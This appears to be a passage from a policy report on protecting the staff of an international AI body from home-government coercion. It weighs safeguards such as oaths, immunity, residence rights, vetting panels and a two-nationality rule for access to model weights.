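Most AI specialists would return to companies rather than ministries, which weakens the hold that governments have over seconded staff. But the companies at the frontier are mainly American and Chinese, and they depend on their governments for contracts, permits and access to chips, so they might be reluctant to hire an official with a record of defying Washington or Beijing. MAGIC's non-compete clauses could make this worse, because a researcher who could not join another AI project after leaving would have fewer potential private employers and might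 need a government job.

High outside demand for AI skills should make it easier for officials to refuse an order, since those who lose their posts can quickly find others. In 2025, American companies reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. An AI body could not match such pay, so it might lose people to recruiters well before any government put pressure on them.

Demand for AI researchers protects only those who are free to take the jobs. If a Chinese researcher and their spouse and children need permission to travel, the researcher cannot rely on an offer from California. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg concluded that the restrictions might push ambitious Chinese specialists to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Chinese nationals who had left with their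 families would be best able to resist Beijing at an AI body, but Beijing would have little reason to accept them as its share of the staff.

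## Safeguards for an AI body's staff and what each would stop

A government could demand that a national who works for an AI body stop work, come home, hand over the body's secrets, or secretly work for the government while staying in his post. The body's designers can choose from at least nine safeguards, most of which have some precedent in an existing organization. Each safeguard helps against one or two of these four demands and does little about the rest.

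| Safeguard | What it does most to block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oath of independence | Open requests for secrets | Covert work |
| Duty to report approaches | Covert work, if the official is willing to report | Orders to stop work |
| Direct hiring instead of secondment | Recall by a ministry | Laws that bind every citizen |
| Career contract and pension | Going home for the sake of the next job | Threats to the family |
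| Residence rights for staff and families | Orders to come home | Orders to stop work |
| Immunity with no exception for nationals | Forced testimony, and prosecution for official work | Exit bans and lost passports |
| Waiver by a panel | Pressure on the executive head to give up an official | Governments that never ask for a waiver |
| Advance licences in the treaty | Orders to stop work | Orders to come home |
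| Access only by two people of different nationality | Theft of model weights | Methods that staff carry in their heads |

### The oath and the duty to report

An AI body could copy the UN's oath almost word for word. The oath gives an official a respectable reason to refuse an open request, and it gives the executive head grounds to dismiss him if he agrees to one. It does little to stop covert work, because someone willing to deceive his colleagues will also sign an oath. Arkady Shevchenko, for example, signed the UN's oath and broke it by serving both the Soviet and American governments.

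A duty to report approaches is more practical. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) requires staff with access to classified information to report immediately to the Commission's security authority any approach they consider suspicious or unusual. The same office handles all contacts with national security services about clearances. At an AI body, the executive head could use a report to move an official to other work before the pressure succeeded. The duty would also make discipline easier, since the body would need to prove only that an official had hidden a meeting, not what the official said there.

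A Chinese official who complied with a duty to report approaches might break China's intelligence law. The body would have to keep reports confidential and avoid any protest that identified the person who made them. It should also limit the duty to requests about the body's work, which would be enough. A broader duty might lead staff to avoid foreign colleagues, as the Soviet officials in New York did.

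### Contracts, pensions and residence

Direct hiring takes away a ministry's power to recall its employee, which is why UNMOVIC put its inspectors on UN contracts. Under one NATO vacancy notice, an outside hire gets a three-year contract that may become indefinite. Someone on loan from a member government also gets three years, but can stay for up to three more only if that government agrees.

Direct hiring does not protect staff from a law that binds every citizen of their home country. Eric Iverson was employed directly by the International Criminal Court, and American sanctions still stopped his work. Direct hiring may also leave the body with less expertise, as it did at UNMOVIC. If an AI body could not recruit enough specialists, it could borrow some from governments and keep them away from model weights and inspection reports.

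Career contracts protect officials from a quiet refusal to renew. Among the Americans the UN dismissed, those who held such contracts fared far better before its tribunal in 1953 than those who did not. But thirty-year careers may not suit AI research, where skills go out of date quickly. The judges of the International Criminal Court serve a single nine-year term, so nobody has to approve a second one. A long, non-renewable contract for AI researchers would have much the same effect, provided they had something to live on afterwards. The body could pay them for as long as its non-compete clauses kept them out of other AI work. Pension rights should begin early and belong to the official alone, because the Soviet mission took its nationals' pension contributions when they left the UN.

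An official also needs somewhere to live after a quarrel with his government. The three Chinese verbatim reporters lost their right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. American law lets some retired international officials and their spouses become permanent residents, but generally only after at least 15 years in the country (8 U.S.C. § 1101(a)(27)(I)). An AI body's agreement with its host state could grant residence to officials and their close families from the first day, and let them keep it after their contracts ended. It could also provide a travel document for anyone whose government cancelled his passport.

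Residence rights help only relatives who have left their home country. A government that requires its AI specialists' families to ask permission to travel, as China reportedly does, could refuse to let them go. The body could respond by withholding access to model weights from each employee until his spouse and children are free to join him. Beijing might then decline to let its nationals serve, or it might let the spouse and children leave and put pressure on parents and siblings instead, since no rule of the body's could bring a whole family to Geneva.

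### Immunity and the power to waive it

The European Union's protocol on privileges and immunities protects officials for their official acts in every member state, "whatever their nationality". An AI body's treaty could use the same words and forbid reservations, which would prevent the exceptions that several countries made by reservation to the UN's convention. This would protect an official from prosecution for doing the body's work and let him refuse to testify about what he had learned from its files, as Mary Jane Keeney could.

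Chemical weapons inspectors have stronger protection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the authorities of a country under inspection may not arrest them, search their papers or enter their living quarters. The annex takes these protections from specific articles of diplomatic law, and it leaves out the article that reduces a diplomat's immunity in his own country. But the full protection lasts only from an inspector's arrival in the inspected country until his departure, so it does not cover him when he goes home to see his parents. An AI body's staff would be in most danger on visits home, so its treaty should at least put in writing the right the UN claims to see any official under arrest and learn the charges. Immunity would still not get an official out of the country, as Dumitru Mazilu found in Romania.

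National courts must normally accept an executive head's finding that an act was official, so a government that wants to try its national has good reason to pressure the executive head. The director-general of the chemical weapons organization can waive an inspector's immunity alone, and José Bustani's removal showed how vulnerable that one person can be. Under the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, by contrast, only an absolute majority of the judges can waive the immunity of a judge or the prosecutor, although the prosecutor alone decides for his own staff. An AI body could give every such decision to a panel of, say, five former judges, none of them a national of the state making the request. A deadline of about a month would address the reasonable objection that panels are slow.

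A panel can protect an official only from governments that ask for a waiver, and Poland never asked in Alicja Wesołowska's case.

### Licences agreed in advance

The export regulations that might stop an American from working for an AI body already contain an exemption that could serve as a model. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives foreign inspectors standing permission to learn about technology by looking at American equipment or talking to people, in the United States or elsewhere. It also covers the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the U.S.", which an American engineer at an AI body would rely on every day.

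The exemption has limits that would matter much more for AI than for chemical weapons. The parallel permission for nuclear safeguards covers equipment and software but excludes everything on the US government's "Very Sensitive List" and many encryption products. For both chemical and nuclear inspections, nationals of a few countries that the United States lists as supporting terrorism need separate approval to use certain powerful computers. If Washington drafted a similar exemption for an AI body, it would probably exclude the most advanced models and chips first.

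It is also only a regulation, which the Commerce Department can amend. A treaty could go further by requiring each member to authorize its nationals' work for the body under all its export, sanctions and exit laws, and to keep that authorization in force while it remained a member. A government could then lawfully stop its nationals from working for the body only by leaving it, perhaps after a year's notice.

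In the United States, even a treaty exemption would need legislation from Congress, because American courts do not apply every treaty directly and a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. It would be safer to write the exemption into the export and sanctions statutes. Congress has already put an exemption for the exchange of information into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the president cannot remove it by declaring an emergency. Iverson would not have needed to sue if a similar exemption had covered the official work of international staff.

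A government could still summon a licensed national home or take away their passport, because a licence to work abroad gives no right to stay there. The licence also would not protect staff from a government that ignored its own laws, though that government would at least have to break them openly.

### Two people of different nationality

A two-person rule prevents anyone from opening, copying or changing a model's weights alone. The rule is much stronger if the two people must share no nationality. Britain and the United States used such an arrangement for the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963. A launch required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American.

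A looser version protects the internet directory that translates names such as un.org into numerical addresses. The directory depends on one master key, which staff can use only when several volunteers are present. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* requires the volunteers to come from outside the organizations that manage the directory and to be geographically diverse "in the aggregate", but sets no strict rule on nationality. The first list, in the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *ICANN names trusted community representatives*, assigned seven volunteers from six countries to the site in Virginia, two of them from the United States. Using the key takes at least three volunteers, so those present could not all have been American.

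An AI body could adopt a stricter two-person rule that requires the two people to have different nationalities. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the people with access to the weights share a nationality and that their government can compel 10 of them. Under an ordinary two-person rule, the government could use any two of those 10, which gives it 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Under the stricter rule it would have none, even if it could compel all 40, because they share a nationality.

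Choosing pairs at random is a weaker substitute. If 10 of 200 staff are compelled, 45 of the 19,900 possible pairs consist of two compelled people, so the chance of picking such a pair is about 0.2%. But a government that wants the weights has to succeed only once, and over 100 separate sessions the chance of at least one such pair is about 20%.

Several things would break the result:

- **Agents of other nationalities.** If the government recruits one foreigner among the other 160, he can pair with any of its 10 nationals, which makes 10 usable pairs. Five recruits would make at least 50.
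- **Allied governments.** An ally that can compel five of its own nationals also adds 50 pairs. The body could treat close allies as one nationality for this purpose, but members would argue about who belonged in which group.
- **Recall of all 40.** If the remaining 160 people come equally from four countries, they can still form 9,600 valid pairs and the work can go on. If all 160 are of one nationality, there are no valid pairs left, and nobody can use the model.

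A recall is the most awkward of these for a body dominated by the United States and China. It could leave the laboratory idle under the two-nationality rule, and the executive head would be under heavy pressure to suspend that rule. The other government would then need only two of its own people to take the weights. A body with staff from many countries would not have to choose between stopping work and suspending the rule, which is a practical reason to recruit widely. Requiring one American and one Chinese national for each session would be worse than requiring any two different nationalities, because either government could then stop all work by calling its people home.

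Even if a government can get around the rule by recruiting foreigners, the rule still makes its task harder. A government can compel its own citizens by law, but it has to bribe, persuade or blackmail a foreigner, who may report the attempt.

The rule also has to cover people with two passports and the administrators who maintain the access system, since a single administrator could otherwise switch it off. It would apply to changes in the training data as well as to the weights, but it would be weaker for the data because a second person who approves thousands of documents a day could easily miss 250 bad ones. The rule cannot protect methods that staff remember.

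Both sites for the internet's master key are in the United States, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) notes, so the American government could send police into them regardless of the volunteers' nationalities. An AI body could reduce that risk by splitting the decryption key among several countries, as Forethought suggests for its project.

### Who clears the staff

None of these safeguards settles who decides whether a person is fit to see secrets. Governments have a strong case for vetting, because a body that hired without background checks would be easy to infiltrate and only governments hold police and intelligence files. They may also refuse to share secrets with people they have not cleared, and the body might be unable to do its job without those secrets. The IAEA needed help from nuclear-weapon states to assess what its inspectors found in Iraq, according to Nonpro Archive's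 *South Africa* (2023), a summary of an analysis from the early 1990s. According to the same analysis, weapons information from South Africa, which had just given up its bombs, would need stricter protection than the agency usually provided.

But if a home government's clearance is a condition of employment, the government can end the employment by withdrawing the clearance. According to the lawyer Van Achter, all NATO staff must hold a clearance, and NATO must end an appointment if the official's country withdraws or does not renew it. NATO's Appeals Board held in *Decision No. 18* (1972) that it could not review such decisions by member states. In January 2014 the board ruled that a dismissal remained lawful even after the national authority restored the clearance. An official who lost his job through his government's mistake could apply to come back, but seems to have had no other remedy.

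NATO can accept this rule because its members are allies and its staff do not inspect them. At an AI body with American and Chinese staff, the same rule would give each government a power over its nationals that the American loyalty boards never formally had.

#### The European compromise

The European Union's institutions, including the atomic energy community Euratom, have a better arrangement for classified information. The national authority investigates, but the Commission's security office makes the decision. If the government will not assure the office that it knows of nothing adverse about the official, the official can ask for a hearing, and the office can ask the government to explain. The official can appeal against the office's decision under the staff rules, and against the government's under national law.

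If the government confirms its finding, the European Commission must still refuse the official access to secrets. He is then barred from posts that involve them but does not automatically lose his job, so for someone who does other useful work, the threat is very different from NATO's.

The rules also deal with delay, which is how William Hinton lost his consultancy. When a clearance comes up for renewal and the government has reported nothing adverse within two months, the Commission can extend it for up to a year. In exceptional cases, after consulting a new official's government, it can let him start on a temporary clearance for up to six months. That clearance doesn't cover the highest category of secrets. A government can still block an official by staying silent for long enough, because he must then move to other duties.

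The European Commission must tell the national authority if it learns that an official with a security clearance poses a security risk. This rule is sensible within the EU, but it would be dangerous for an AI body to copy. If the body passed its suspicions about a Chinese researcher to Beijing, he could be imprisoned.

#### Objections to inspectors

The IAEA and the chemical weapons organization let the country under inspection object to an inspector, rather than asking his home government to approve him. An objection keeps him out of that country only. Under the IAEA's model agreement, published by FAS, the agency must obtain the inspected state's consent to each inspector and propose someone else if the state objects. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board.

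In September 2023, Iran used these rules to remove about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, according to Axios' *IAEA* (2023). The IAEA said they were experts in uranium enrichment. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, condemned the step but conceded that the agreement "formally permitted" it. *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim, connected the removals with a recent move against Iran that France, Germany, Britain and the United States had sponsored on the agency's board. If that is right, the inspectors lost their access because of what their governments had done. States can also use this power quietly. When Iran asked for the removal of certain inspectors in 2007, the agency's spokesperson said the details were confidential between the agency and Iran (*Statement by IAEA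 Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran*, 2007).

The Chemical Weapons Convention has tighter rules on when a state can reject an inspector. A state accepts an inspector unless it objects within 30 days, and a later objection takes another 30 days to take effect. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the inspection team. If a state's refusals obstruct inspections, the director-general can refer them to the Executive Council. Euratom gives governments even less power over who inspects them. Its 1957 treaty requires the Commission to consult a state before an inspector's first visit there, but the state has no veto. If the state blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask for an order from the president of the European Court of Justice, who has three days to decide.

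An AI body could combine these practices. Each government could investigate its nationals and send its findings, with reasons, to the body's vetting panel. An adverse finding would bar the official from that government's secrets and laboratories, but the panel would decide his access to everything else. If the US government distrusted an American inspector, it could keep him out of laboratories in California but could not stop him from working in Shanghai. If a government missed the deadline for sending its findings, the panel could rely on records from other countries where the candidate had lived.

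This would not satisfy a government that feared its national would reveal its secrets to foreigners from memory. That fear is legitimate when the person has worked on military AI, and the body might do better not to hire such people. For most other posts, a criminal record check and the panel's own interviews would probably be enough.

An AI body may also be able to reduce the number of secrets its inspectors see. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), much of the work went into a technique that would let inspectors measure weapon components with no possibility of learning how to design one. The measurements also had to be credible and independent. The two governments never put material under the system, but Shea recommended it in *The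 Trilateral Initiative* as a starting point for later verification. An AI body's inspectors could similarly use equipment that reported only whether a training run had stayed below an agreed limit. They would then have little to hand over if their governments demanded it, and fewer people would insist that they get security clearances.

### Accountability without national control

A critic could fairly ask who would control the staff. They would have access to some of the most powerful technology, no government could recall or dismiss them, and courts could not try them for their official work. This objection becomes more serious as the safeguards become more successful, particularly at a body that built advanced AI rather than only inspecting it.

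The safeguards would stop individual governments from directing staff, but member states could still direct the body together by setting its mandate and budget. They could also dismiss its executive head for serious misconduct after a fair hearing. Officials who disobeyed the head could lose their jobs. Immunity would not cover private crimes, and the waiver panel could lift it for official acts.

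The record of international organizations partly supports this answer and partly supports the critics. In August 2005 Alexander Yakovlev, a Russian procurement officer at the UN, pleaded guilty in New York to fraud and money laundering after Kofi Annan waived his immunity. The same month, an independent inquiry found that Benon Sevan, the Cypriot head of the UN's oil-for-food programme for Iraq, had taken about $147,000 in kickbacks, which he denied. American prosecutors charged him in 2007, but he had gone home to Cyprus and never stood trial. His own country shielded him, so tighter control by home governments would not have helped.

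An official who stole model weights for his government could expect the same shelter. Article 194 of the Euratom treaty requires each member state to treat a breach of Euratom secrecy as an offence against its own security, and to prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction when another member concerned or the Commission asks. An AI body's treaty could also require the suspect's own country to send him to another member for trial if it did not prosecute him. A government that had ordered the theft would probably refuse, but it would then be openly breaching the treaty.

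Some of the safeguards also restrain the staff. With the two-nationality rule, a rogue researcher could not take or alter a model without a partner from another country. If the access system automatically sent its records to every member state, the executive head could not hide an unauthorized session, even one he had ordered. Outside auditors could inspect the body the same way it inspects others, and staff could have a protected way to report misconduct directly to the member states.

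These arrangements would be less reliable if the body's leaders and senior staff agreed to misuse its AI. The last check would then be the host state, which could cut the power or send in the police. The designers would have to leave the host state enough control of the site to do that in an emergency, but a host government that wanted the model for itself could use the same control to try to take it.
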